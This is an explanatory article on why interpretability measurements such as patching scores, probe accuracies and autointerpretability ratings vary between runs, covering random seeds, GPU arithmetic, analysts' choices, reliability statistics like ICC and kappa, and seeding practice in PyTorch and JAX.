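# Reproducibility of interpretability metrics: random seeds, deterministic computation and repeated runs

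## Where chance enters an interpretability measurement

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of this work produces numerical measurements, such as how strongly one part of a network affects an answer, how accurately a small classifier can detect a concept inside the network, or how well a sentence describes one of the network's internal patterns. A measurement is reproducible if repeating it gives the same number. Often it doesn't, for largely unrelated reasons. The number can change when researchers use a new sample of test sentences, when a graphics processor (GPU) adds up terms in a different order, or when researchers score the output differently.

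A *run* is one complete execution of a measurement, from loading the model to computing the final number. A *seed* is the starting value of a pseudo-random number generator, the routine that supplies a program with random-looking numbers. A generator given the same seed always produces the same sequence.

Most of the networks studied are language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Within each layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is small enough to study exhaustively, has 12 layers with 12 heads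 each.

### What comes out of each measurement

Activation patching tests whether a component matters by replacing its activation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three passes through the model. The first runs a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and stores the activations. The second runs a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"). The third repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's activation restored from the clean pass. If the model answers "Paris" again, the component carried information needed for that answer. The change in the output is recorded as one number per component.

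Attribution patching estimates that number with less computation. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in a model. Because the estimate is a linear approximation, it can miss nonlinear effects.

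A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to researchers, carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers often build one by keeping the parts that score highest under patching. They then grade the circuit by how much of the behaviour remains when they switch off the rest of the model.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's activations. It yields an accuracy and a set of weights. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

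A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push the output towards some behaviour. One common method takes the average activation on examples of the behaviour and subtracts the average on examples without it. The results are the vector and the change in behaviour it causes at a given strength.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with its activation on each token. Training produces the features without labels.

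Often, a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and names the feature with an explanation, such as "words about the sea". A language model also rates how well the explanation predicts when the feature is active, which gives each feature a single autointerpretability score.

### One attention head from start to finish

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper traces most of this ability to 26 attention heads, including three "name mover" heads that copy the remaining name to the output. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the importance of one of these three, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero).

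Chance first enters when the prompts are sampled. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, this logit difference averaged 3.56. Two researchers who each draw their own 500 prompts will get slightly different averages.

The corrupted prompts can be a second source of chance. Wang and colleagues replaced the original names with three unrelated random names. Zhang and Nanda compared two other methods. One replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer and involves no randomness once the clean prompt exists. The other adds random noise to the numbers that represent the second "John" as it enters the model, with new noise for each repetition.

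A GPU rounds during arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The order may depend on the batch size, which is the number of prompts the GPU processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changing only the batch size shifted the activations of three newer models by roughly one per cent in one common 16-bit number format.

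Finally the researcher turns outputs into a score. With LD for the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda use

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

so that 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything. If the clean prompt gives 3.5, the corrupted prompt −3.5 and the patched pass −1.4, the effect is 2.1 / 7, or 0.3. The researcher averages this over all prompts.

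Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction. They kept the clean prompt, inserted the head's activation from the corrupted prompt along the direct path from head to output, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. The drop was large for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Both procedures measure "the importance of head 9.9", but there is no reason to expect them to give the same figure.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. Most of the gap probably comes from different scoring rules. When the model's most likely next word is neither name, a test that requires the right name as the top prediction marks the answer wrong, but a test that compares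 only the two names can still mark it correct.

Researchers also have to choose a cut-off between important and unimportant heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected when its effect was two standard deviations from the average head's. Using logit difference over 500 prompts, they detected one of the three name movers under each method of corruption, name replacement and noise. Using the probability of the right name, they detected one under name replacement and none under noise. Head 0.10 appeared to hurt performance under noise, although the earlier circuit analysis had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs with ordinary text, and they recommend name replacement.

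This example lacks two sources of variation. The first is training, because GPT-2 small's weights are already fixed. Training a probe or an SAE would add variation from the random initial weights and the order of the training examples. The second is a language model that judges the result, as is done for feature explanations, which can add a good deal of variation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an agent, a language model with interpretability tools, that examines a model trained to follow a known decision rule and proposes what the rule is. On one easy model, all five runs recovered the rule. On a harder one, no run recovered it fully, most runs proposed structurally different rules, and their accuracy ranged from 0.47 to 0.87.

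### Requested draws, numerical differences and choices

Some of this variation comes from random number generators that programmers call deliberately, and some is an unintended by-product of arithmetic. The rest comes from analysts' decisions, which are not random but still make two laboratories' numbers differ.

| Where a second run can differ | Kind of cause | What removes the difference |
|---|---|---|
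| Prompts drawn from templates | Requested draw | A seed, or a saved list of prompts |
| Random names or noise in corrupted prompts | Requested draw | A seed |
| Initial weights and training order (probes, SAEs) | Requested draw | A seed for each |
| Order in which the GPU adds numbers | Numerical difference | Deterministic algorithms, in an unchanged environment |
| Batch size | Numerical difference | The same batches, or batch-invariant software |
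| Corruption method, metric, cut-off | Analyst's choice | Nothing; only repetition under other choices measures it |
| Language-model judge | All three | Seeds and fixed settings in part; repetition measures the rest |

Seeds make the random draws that a program requests repeatable, provided that every draw is seeded. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gave an image classifier separate seeds for its initial weights, the order of its data and the random alterations to its training images. Fixing all three produced the same network every time, but fixing only one or two did not reduce the variation between full-length training runs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) accordingly advises researchers to record each random state separately, along with software, hardware and deterministic settings.

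Deterministic algorithms remove some of the numerical differences. They return bitwise identical output when given the same input in the same environment. Khatri trained 864 probes with a fixed seed, then repeated the whole sweep on the same stored activations, and all 7,776 accuracy figures were identical. But deterministic mode does not make the results for a prompt in a batch of 4 agree with those for the same prompt in a batch of 16, because the GPU receives a different input in each case.

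The best-known figures for the size of these effects come from training whole networks. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) summarises results from Pham and colleagues, who found that requested randomness could shift a model's accuracy by up to 10.8%. Hardware and software effects alone could shift overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. During training, a rounding difference can grow over thousands of steps. Patching one head takes only three passes per prompt, so its numerical differences should usually be much smaller, though they could still move a head near the cut-off from one side to the other.

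Analysts' decisions have been studied for longer outside machine learning, where they are usually called "researcher degrees of freedom". *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cites studies in which independent teams analysed the same data and reached opposing results. The only way to learn how much a decision matters is to repeat the measurement with a different defensible decision, because changing the seed leaves the analyst's decisions the same.

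Repeated runs with different seeds are also necessary where seeding works perfectly, because a fixed seed returns the same 500 prompts each time, which hides the variation between samples without reducing it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's importance score depends on which clean and corrupted prompts the researcher drew, so it is not a fixed property of the component. For connections in GPT-2 small, they found that the standard deviation of exact single-prompt scores was often about half the mean. With that much variation, the standard error of an average is about 2% of the mean for 500 independent prompts and about 11% for 20.

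### An early case: classifiers retrained in 2019

Concern about seeds in interpretability predates most of the methods above. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained convolutional and recurrent text classifiers on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital notes, using ten different seeds for each classifier and keeping all other settings identical. They then used attention weights, gradients and LIME to estimate which words had driven the decision on each test text. LIME alters the text and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the prediction.

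Accuracy held fairly steady, with an average standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for the convolutional networks, but on average 40–60% of the most important units in the explanations differed between seeds. In one example, two networks classified the same sentence correctly with high confidence but attended to entirely different words. Experiments on attention with 100 seeds gave similar results. Averaging a network's weights over the course of training cut the standard deviation of performance by 72% on average and made the explanations more similar.

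Each seed produced a different network, and two networks may well reach the same answer from different words. The explanations could therefore disagree because the networks do, so the experiment does not establish that the explanation methods failed. Madhyastha and Jain asked whether an interpretation belongs to one trained network or to a whole class of them. LIME further complicates the comparison because it alters texts at random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the same distinction for SHAP, another widely used attribution method, between chance in building the model and chance in computing the explanation.

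Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, removed that second entry point. They fine-tuned 200 models per task with different seeds and explained the predictions with a deterministic method. They kept only models of statistically equal accuracy and texts on which all these models agreed. When a single word decided the class ("John" or "James"), the explanations were almost identical across seeds. When the absence of "John" marked a class, the correlation between one model's explanation and the average of the others dropped to around 0.7. Real tasks differed even more widely, with steadier explanations for sorting astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news from opinion in the press. A figure like the 40–60% from 2019 therefore describes particular classifiers on particular tasks, and researchers would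 have to measure it again for another task.

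## Repeatability, reliability and validity

Madhyastha and Jain counted how many of the most important words changed between seeds. Loncour and colleagues correlated one model's explanation with the average of the others, and Khatri checked whether accuracy figures came out identical. Such measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same metric. A score may barely change between runs and still fail to distinguish features, because all features score alike. It may also repeat exactly and rank features consistently while measuring something other than the property it is named after. Metrology, the science of measurement, and psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, have separate terms for these cases.

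### Terms from metrology and psychometrics

The standard vocabulary of metrology comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. JCGM defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, and with measurements made close together in time. In its definition of a reproducibility condition, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. It defines *measurement reproducibility* as precision, meaning how closely repeated results agree, under those changed conditions. The draft of the vocabulary's next edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps both terms.

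For a measurement on a neural network, repeatability is agreement between runs that use the same code, model weights, prompts, software and GPU. Reproducibility is agreement between runs after stated conditions have changed, such as the GPU or the laboratory. Neither term means much without a list of those conditions, and JCGM advises stating both what changed and what stayed the same. For example, two researchers could both say they had tested repeatability if one repeated a measurement with the same seed and deterministic algorithms and got bitwise identical numbers, while the other changed only the seed and got a wide spread.

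Medical researchers apply the same two terms to human observers. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a repeatability study has one observer assess the same patients several times, and a reproducibility study has different observers assess them. When researchers score feature explanations, language-model judges take the place of the observers.

Test-retest reliability comes from psychometrics and is a different property from repeatability and reproducibility. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, define reliability as an instrument's ability to distinguish between individuals or objects, and agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. Repeatability and reproducibility are both about agreement. For example, a bathroom scale with an error of one kilogram distinguishes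 between adults well but between newborns poorly, although its readings agree equally closely in both groups.

Repeated runs cannot establish validity, which is the degree to which a score measures what researchers say it measures. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied only the reliability of the scores that language models give to explanations of SAE features. They call reliability a precondition for any claim of validity.

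### A stable part and an error

Psychometric theory treats an observed score as the sum of a stable part and an error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write the simplest version as

score = μ + r + v

where μ is the average over the whole population of items, r is the amount by which one item always stands above or below that average, and v is an error that changes with every measurement. The model assumes that r and v follow normal distributions and that the errors are independent and average out to zero.

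The variance of the scores then has two components, the variance of r between items and the variance of v within them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share that lies between items:

ICC = between-item variance / (between-item variance + error variance)

With an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) near 1, almost all the differences among the scores would appear again in another run. At 0.5, half the variance in the scores comes from stable differences and half from error.

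The standard error of measurement is the square root of the error variance. It gives the typical size of the error in the metric's own units, so it describes agreement, while the ICC has no units and describes reliability.

Statisticians call μ + r the "true score", which is a little misleading because it is the average over endless repetitions and so includes any error that recurs in every run. If a metric overstates every feature's score by 0.1 in every run, the ICC stays the same.

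### Four features, two runs

Suppose a language model scores the explanations of four features, and a researcher then repeats the whole measurement.

| Feature | Run one | Run two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mean of all four | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Every feature moved by 0.2 and B replaced A at the top, but a researcher who looked only at the means would see perfect agreement.

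To find the ICC, start with the differences between features. Their averages lie 0.25, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.25 from the overall mean, and the squares of these deviations add up to 0.17. Multiplying by the two runs and dividing by three (one less than the number of features) gives the mean square between features, 0.1133. Next come the differences within features. Each of the eight scores lies 0.1 from its feature's average, so the squares add up to 0.08. Dividing by four (eight scores minus four averages) gives the mean square within features, 0.02, which estimates the error variance. For k runs, the formula that Liljequist and colleagues derive is

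ICC(1,1) = (between − within) / (between + (k − 1) × within)

which here is 0.0933 / 0.1333, or 0.70. The standard error of measurement is the square root of 0.02, or 0.14.

The top feature changed because A's lead in run one was small relative to the error in the scores. Each score contains an error, so the difference between two features' scores within one run has a standard error of 0.14 × √2, or 0.20. A's lead was 0.3, only one and a half times as large.

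However, four features are far too few to estimate an ICC precisely. Under the model's assumptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.98. An estimate is negative when the mean square within features exceeds the mean square between them, even though the population value cannot be negative. Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative result as a bad estimate, most likely to occur in small samples. Some of the ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues report for explanation scores are slightly negative.

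### Which ICC

ICC(1,1) suits interchangeable runs. Van der Ben and colleagues use it when each run draws a fresh random set of example passages for every feature, because the first draw for one feature is unrelated to the first draw for another.

When two language models each explain or judge all the features, one may be systematically stricter than the other. ICC(2,1) adds a term for this bias to the statistical model and counts its variance in the denominator, so it measures absolute agreement. ICC(3,1) leaves that variance out of the denominator and measures only whether the items keep their order and spacing.

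Suppose a second judge's scores again differ from run one by 0.2, but every score is lower: 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.0. The order of the features is unchanged. ICC(3,1) is 1.00 and ICC(2,1) is 0.81. A researcher who wants the best-explained feature would choose A with either judge, but one who keeps only features above 0.5, or compares a mean with another laboratory's, would be misled. An ordinary correlation would also be 1.00, which is why Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, rejects it as a measure of whether a judge's scores repeat.

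Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three versions of the ICC rather than picking one from a flow chart before looking at the data, as researchers often do. If the values nearly coincide, there is little sign of bias and ICC(1,1) is enough. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), bias is present, ICC(1,1) is misleading, and researchers should report both of the others. For the scores in the table above, ICC(1,1) is 0.70, ICC(2,1) is 0.68 and ICC(3,1) is 0.62. Because ICC(3,1) is not higher than ICC(2,1), there is no sign of bias.

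The second 1 in each name means that the coefficient applies to a single score. Averaging k runs divides the error variance by k:

ICC(1,k) = between-item variance / (between-item variance + error variance / k)

In the four-feature example, the average of two runs has an ICC of 0.82, and averaging four runs would raise it to 0.90. In practice, an average can be much more reliable than a single measurement. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* (2021), which had listeners rate recordings of emotional speech, reports an ICC of 0.751 for a single rating and 0.99 for the average.

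An ICC for averages therefore supports only claims about averages. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three language models repeatedly assess the state of callers in call-centre conversations. Only 31 of 213 metrics met their reliability criteria. Some metrics that were too unstable to describe one caller at one moment were stable after averaging. Krzemińska and colleagues would use these in later analysis, but not to adapt a system to a caller in real time. By the same reasoning, the reliability of a feature score averaged over ten runs does not justify choosing features after one run.

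### Cut-offs

van der Ben and colleagues follow a common convention: an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and anything higher excellent. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* (2023) lists a rival convention in which 0.60 to 0.74 is already good and excellence starts at 0.75. The four features' 0.70 is moderate under one scheme and good under the other. The same review adds that no value is the accepted standard, and that the usual cut-offs presuppose at least 30 varied items and three raters. It advises researchers to judge by the confidence interval and not by the estimate alone. On that advice, the four features would get no label at all, since their interval stretches from poor to excellent.

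How high the ICC should be depends on how the scores are used. Tempest-Walters accepts 0.75 for scores that only prompt an expert to look again, and notes that decisions about individual cases may need a higher value. In interpretability, a lower ICC is acceptable for comparing averages over hundreds of features than for deciding to steer a model with one particular feature.

### Verdicts and sets

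Many interpretability results are categorical judgments, such as whether an attention head is important. Two runs can agree on a high percentage of these judgments by chance, so percentage agreement, the obvious measure of repeatability, can be misleading. If two runs each flag ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as important, with none in common, they still agree on 124 of the 144 heads, or 86%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

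kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that would result if each run assigned its verdicts at random but kept its own proportions. In the GPT-2 example it is 87%, so kappa is −0.07, slightly worse than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues give an example with a higher kappa, in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal and agree on 17 (85%). One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so the expected agreement is 52% and kappa is 0.69. This means the obstetricians disagree about 0.31 times as often as they would by chance. For verdicts on an ordered scale, such as low, medium and high, a weighted kappa treats a one-step disagreement as less serious than a two-step one.

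When most verdicts are "no" and only the "yes" cases matter, as with the parts of a circuit, researchers often compare the sets of "yes" cases directly. The Jaccard index is the number of members two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The obstetricians agreed that six recordings were abnormal, out of nine that at least one of them called abnormal, so their index is 6/9, or 0.67. The two sets of heads with no members in common have an index of 0.

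For rankings, the sets are usually the top k items, and the choice of k can determine the result. In the four-feature example, the Jaccard index is 0 for the top-one lists, {A} and {B}, and 1 for the top-two lists, which both contain A and B.

Two runs can also select some of the same features by chance. If each run picks ten features at random from 250, every feature on one list has a 10 in 250 probability of being on the other, so the lists share 0.4 features on average. Van der Ben and colleagues put the corresponding Jaccard index at k / (2N − k), where k is the length of each list and N is the size of the pool, which gives 10/490, or about 0.02. They divide the observed index by this chance level and call the result the lift. Two top-ten lists with five features in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33, and a lift of about 16.

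Lifts for lists of different lengths are not comparable, because the maximum is 49 for ten features out of 250 but only 9 for fifty. When lists are short, each shared feature also changes the lift sharply. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest a lift of 2 as the minimum for trusting a selection, but two top-ten lists that share a single feature already have a lift of 2.6, and two random top-ten lists share at least one feature about a third of the time. A lift from one pair of runs is therefore weak evidence, and van der Ben and colleagues average over all pairs.

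### Where agreement, reliability and validity come apart

A metric that always returns 0.5 agrees perfectly across runs and has a standard error of measurement of zero. But it also has no between-item variance, so its ICC is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Rounding noise in the sixth decimal place would make the ICC computable but close to zero, even though the runs would still agree almost perfectly. The Jaccard index can instead be misleadingly high. If the software breaks ties by feature number, it will select the same "top ten" every time, giving the maximum lift.

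Animal researchers have met a milder form of this problem. In *Interobserver reliability of the 'Welfare Quality® Animal Welfare Assessment Protocol'* (2016), observers examined pigs for signs of poor welfare, some of which, including panting and shivering, never occurred. The observers presumably agreed that no pig showed those signs, but according to the study, no conclusion about the signs' reliability can be trusted.

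In Tempest-Walters, a language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro at its least random setting, assessed 57 treatment plans for fictional rheumatology patients. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written 19 of them. The judge rated each plan low, medium or high on three measures: risk (how much harm a wrong plan could do), policy (how well the plan followed the treatment guideline) and evidence (how well the evidence supported the plan's reasoning). It then repeated the assessment under identical conditions.

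| Rating | Identical in both runs | Weighted kappa | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 88% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Policy | 84% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Evidence | 81% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The risk rating repeated most often but has by far the lowest reliability, because the judge had rated 52 of the 57 plans as high risk and there were almost no differences between plans to reproduce. A judge that chose "high" at random 91% of the time would give matching ratings on about 84% of pairs, so the observed 88% is barely an improvement.

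Most of the judge's ratings repeated, so it should not be called erratic, but the 88% agreement is not evidence that it can tell risky plans from harmless ones. Seven pairs disagreed while only five plans fell outside the "high" category, so on the rare occasions when the judge gave another rating, it seems often not to have done so twice. Tempest-Walters expects the rating to become informative on cases of mixed severity, which is plausible but would need a new test.

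The evidence rating has a different weakness, in that it measures how closely a justification matches the guideline document, which is not the same as clinical correctness. The rating is reliable, with an ICC of 0.77, which is good by the usual cut-offs. Yet on a scale from 1 to 3, the specialists' plans averaged 1.95, level with GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4's 2.11. Tempest-Walters attributes this to the judge's instructions, which allowed it to consult only the guideline. True claims based on newer trials counted as unsupported, and specialists made more of these claims. More runs would have produced the same ranking with greater confidence.

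Interpretability metrics can also be reliable without being valid. If someone scored feature explanations by counting their letters, the counts would differ between features and repeat exactly, giving an ICC of 1, but they would not measure whether the explanations were right.

Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, if the errors are unrelated to the property of interest, the correlation between a score and that property cannot exceed the square root of the ICC. The maximum correlation is 0.84 for an ICC of 0.70 and 0.40 for an ICC of 0.16. Higher reliability raises this maximum but does not guarantee a higher correlation. A metric with an ICC of 1 may correlate perfectly with the property or not at all.

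### A metric and a population together

The ICC is a ratio, so it changes when the items change, even if the metric stays the same. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (2024) therefore describes reliability as a characteristic of a population that depends on how much its members vary.

If a researcher applied the same metric, with the same error, to four features whose stable scores were only half as spread out, the standard error of measurement would still be 0.14, but the ICC would fall from 0.70 to 0.37. If the researcher instead kept the original four features and added four that score exactly 0 in both runs, perhaps because their explanations are very poor, the ICC would rise to 0.91, from moderate to excellent, even though A and B would still swap places in the ranking between runs. The standard error of measurement would also drop, from 0.14 to 0.10, because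 it averages over all eight features and four of them have no error.

An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher explains how they chose the items. Van der Ben and colleagues drew features at random and kept those that became active on their texts, about 250 per experiment. Their coefficients describe features sampled in this way. Researchers often go on to use a shortlist, such as the twenty best-explained features. The coefficients would probably be too high for that shortlist, because its scores lie closer together.

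## What a random seed fixes

Van der Ben and colleagues drew their features at random, and Wang and colleagues drew random names for their prompts. Programs make such draws with a pseudo-random number generator, which stores one or more numbers called its state. An update rule uses fixed arithmetic to replace the state with a new one, and the generator computes its output from the state. The seed sets the first state and therefore determines every later state and output.

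A toy generator has a state that is a whole number from 0 to 15. Its update rule multiplies the state by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Its output is the new state divided by 16. From seed 7, the first four states are 6, 1, 8 and 11, and the outputs are 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. After 16 draws the state is 7 again and the sequence repeats. Practical generators have much larger states. According to JAX's *Pseudorandom numbers*, the generator behind the random functions in NumPy, a numerical library for Python, stores 624 integers and a position, and repeats only after 2^19937 − 1 draws.

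### The order of the draws

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the order of the calls determines which part of a program gets which number. With seed 0, NumPy's first three draws between 0 and 1 are 0.549, 0.715 and 0.603. Suppose a script uses them to choose a name, a place and an object for a prompt. If a colleague adds a line at the top that prints a randomly chosen example, that line uses 0.549, so the script chooses the name with 0.715 and the place with 0.603. Every later draw from that generator also shifts, without an error message, even though the seed is still 0.

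Swapping the order of two random draws can change a result, even with the same seed. The JAX documentation gives the example of a function that adds one draw to twice another. With seed 0, the function returns 1.979, but it would return 1.813 if the program made the two draws in the opposite order.

Two methods run with the same seed can still receive different prompts, which can spoil a comparison between them. Suppose a script generates each prompt just before patching it, and a researcher runs it with each of Zhang and Nanda's two corruption methods. Between the first prompt and the second, the program draws many noise values under the noise method but none under name replacement. If all the draws come from one generator, the two methods share only their first prompt. The researcher can avoid this by generating and saving all the prompts first.

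### Seeding a PyTorch script

Researchers write most interpretability code in PyTorch. A PyTorch script often uses several random number generators, each with its own state, so seeding one doesn't affect the others. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) explains how to seed each one.

| Generator | How to seed it | What it might supply |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, on CPU and GPU | `torch.manual_seed(0)` | A probe's initial weights |
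| Python | `random.seed(0)` | Names for a prompt template |
| NumPy's global generator | `np.random.seed(0)` | A split into training and test sets |
| NumPy `Generator` objects | A seed for each object | The same, in newer code |
| Data-loader workers | A `worker_init_fn` function | Random changes to training examples |
| The data loader itself | Its own seeded `torch.Generator` | The order of training examples |

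`torch.manual_seed` seeds PyTorch's random number generators on the CPU and all GPUs. Some PyTorch functions whose names don't mention randomness still draw random numbers. For example, `torch.svd_lowrank`, which approximates a matrix by a few main directions, can return different results when called twice in a row on the same matrix. Adding it to a script to inspect some activations also changes the random numbers PyTorch draws later.

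`np.random.seed` has no effect on NumPy's `Generator` objects, so they are easy to miss. A `Generator` that a library creates without a seed produces a new sequence in every run, even if the main script seeds everything else.

A data loader supplies training examples in batches, often using several worker processes in parallel. PyTorch reseeds its own random number generator in each worker. For NumPy and Python, the PyTorch documentation recommends a short function that reduces the worker's PyTorch seed to 32 bits and uses it to seed both generators. It also recommends giving the loader its own generator, so that the order of the examples doesn't depend on how many random numbers the rest of the script has drawn.

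Even with the same seeds, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual code revisions or platforms, and results may also differ between CPU and GPU. Saving the prompts to a file is therefore safer than relying on a seed to regenerate them, because the file stays the same after an upgrade. Seeds also do not control the order in which a GPU adds numbers, so fixing that order requires deterministic algorithms.

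### Explicit keys in JAX

JAX, a numerical library from Google, has no hidden global generator. The program creates a key from a seed and passes it to each random function. The function doesn't change the key, so two calls with key 42 both return −0.0283. To get a new number, the program must first split the key into new ones. JAX does both jobs with a hash function, which scrambles its inputs in a fixed way:

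new keys = hash(key, 0) and hash(key, 1)

n draws = hash(key, 1), hash(key, 2), …, hash(key, n)

A draw depends only on its key and its place within the call, not on what other functions did earlier. If a script starts by splitting its first key into separate keys for prompts, noise and probe weights, drawing extra noise doesn't change the prompts or weights. But many programs split a key before each draw and use one of the resulting keys for the next split, so an extra split early in the chain changes all the later keys.

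Keys also make a new mistake possible. Reusing a key gives identical or correlated numbers, so a researcher who forgets to split the key inside a loop would add the same noise to every prompt. JAX also lacks NumPy's guarantee that three single draws match one call for three numbers, so rewriting a loop as one call to save time can change the sample. With key 42, three draws from separate subkeys begin with 0.076, while a single call for three begins with −0.028.

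### Several seeds behind one number

A single seed, such as the "seed 42" in a paper's appendix, often controls the split into training and test data, the choice of prompts, the initial weights, the training order and any text the model generates. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which examines how language models represent whether an answer is correct, used seeds 42, 123 and 456 for its classification experiments. Each seed determined the train/test split, the division of questions into cross-validation folds and the sampled answers used to compute one measure of uncertainty.

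For 10 of 11 models, the probes' AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification) had a standard deviation below 0.02 across seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.20 when probes for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B were applied to a different dataset. The paper suggests a mismatch between dataset and model as the reason. The split and the folds changed together across the three seeds, so their effects cannot be separated.

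The paper's steering experiments used only seed 42 and relied on 617 held-out examples for precision. A large test set reduces the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, but it doesn't measure how much the steering vector would change with different training questions.

An invented example shows what bundling hides. A researcher trains a probe with two splits of the data and two sets of initial weights, and gets these accuracies:

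| | Initial weights 1 | Initial weights 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Split 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

With one bundled seed, the researcher would see only 0.80 (seed 1 for both) and 0.92 (seed 2 for both). From all four runs, the researcher can see that the split accounts for 0.10 of the difference and the weights for 0.02, so collecting more data would make more sense than retraining the probe many times. Bundling can also hide variation altogether. If the second set of weights had lowered accuracy by 0.10, both bundled runs would have given 0.80 and the probe would have looked stable.

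To run all four combinations, the researcher needs a separate generator for each purpose. If a PyTorch function doesn't accept a generator, resetting the global seed just before the call has the same effect. The seeds should differ, because two generators of the same type with the same seed produce the same sequence.

The effects of separate seeds can interact. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied the seed for initial weights and the seed for data order independently. Fixing either seed lowered the standard deviation of performance only slightly. If the two effects had been equally large and additive, fixing one would have cut the standard deviation by about 30%. Much of the variation therefore probably came from particular pairings of weights and order. That would fit the image-classifier experiment described earlier, in which fixing one or two of three seeds did not reduce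 the variation.

### The method's seed and the model's seed

All the seeds so far belong to the measuring method, but the model under study was trained from a seed too. Patching head 9.9 with a thousand prompt seeds gives a precise estimate of that head's importance in the published GPT-2 small, but not in a second GPT-2 small trained from another seed. The training seed of an SAE also belongs to the method. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) reports that the features of one type of SAE are not robust across seeds, even though the language model's weights stayed fixed.

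Which seed to vary depends on the claim. A company studying how its own model works can keep the model's seed fixed, but a claim about how language models in general resolve pronouns needs evidence from several models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across model seeds treat seed-specific details as noise, often without deliberately choosing to. They add that most circuit studies examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint (one saved copy of the weights).

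Training a language model many times is expensive, so researchers mostly rely on a few collections of retrained models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added the largest of these and lists the earlier ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a fault in one GPT-2 run and excludes that run.

| Collection | Models | Seeds | Limitation |
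|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2022) | BERT-base | 25 | Intermediate checkpoints for only five runs |
| GPT-2 reruns (2021) | Small and medium | 5 per size | One medium run is faulty |
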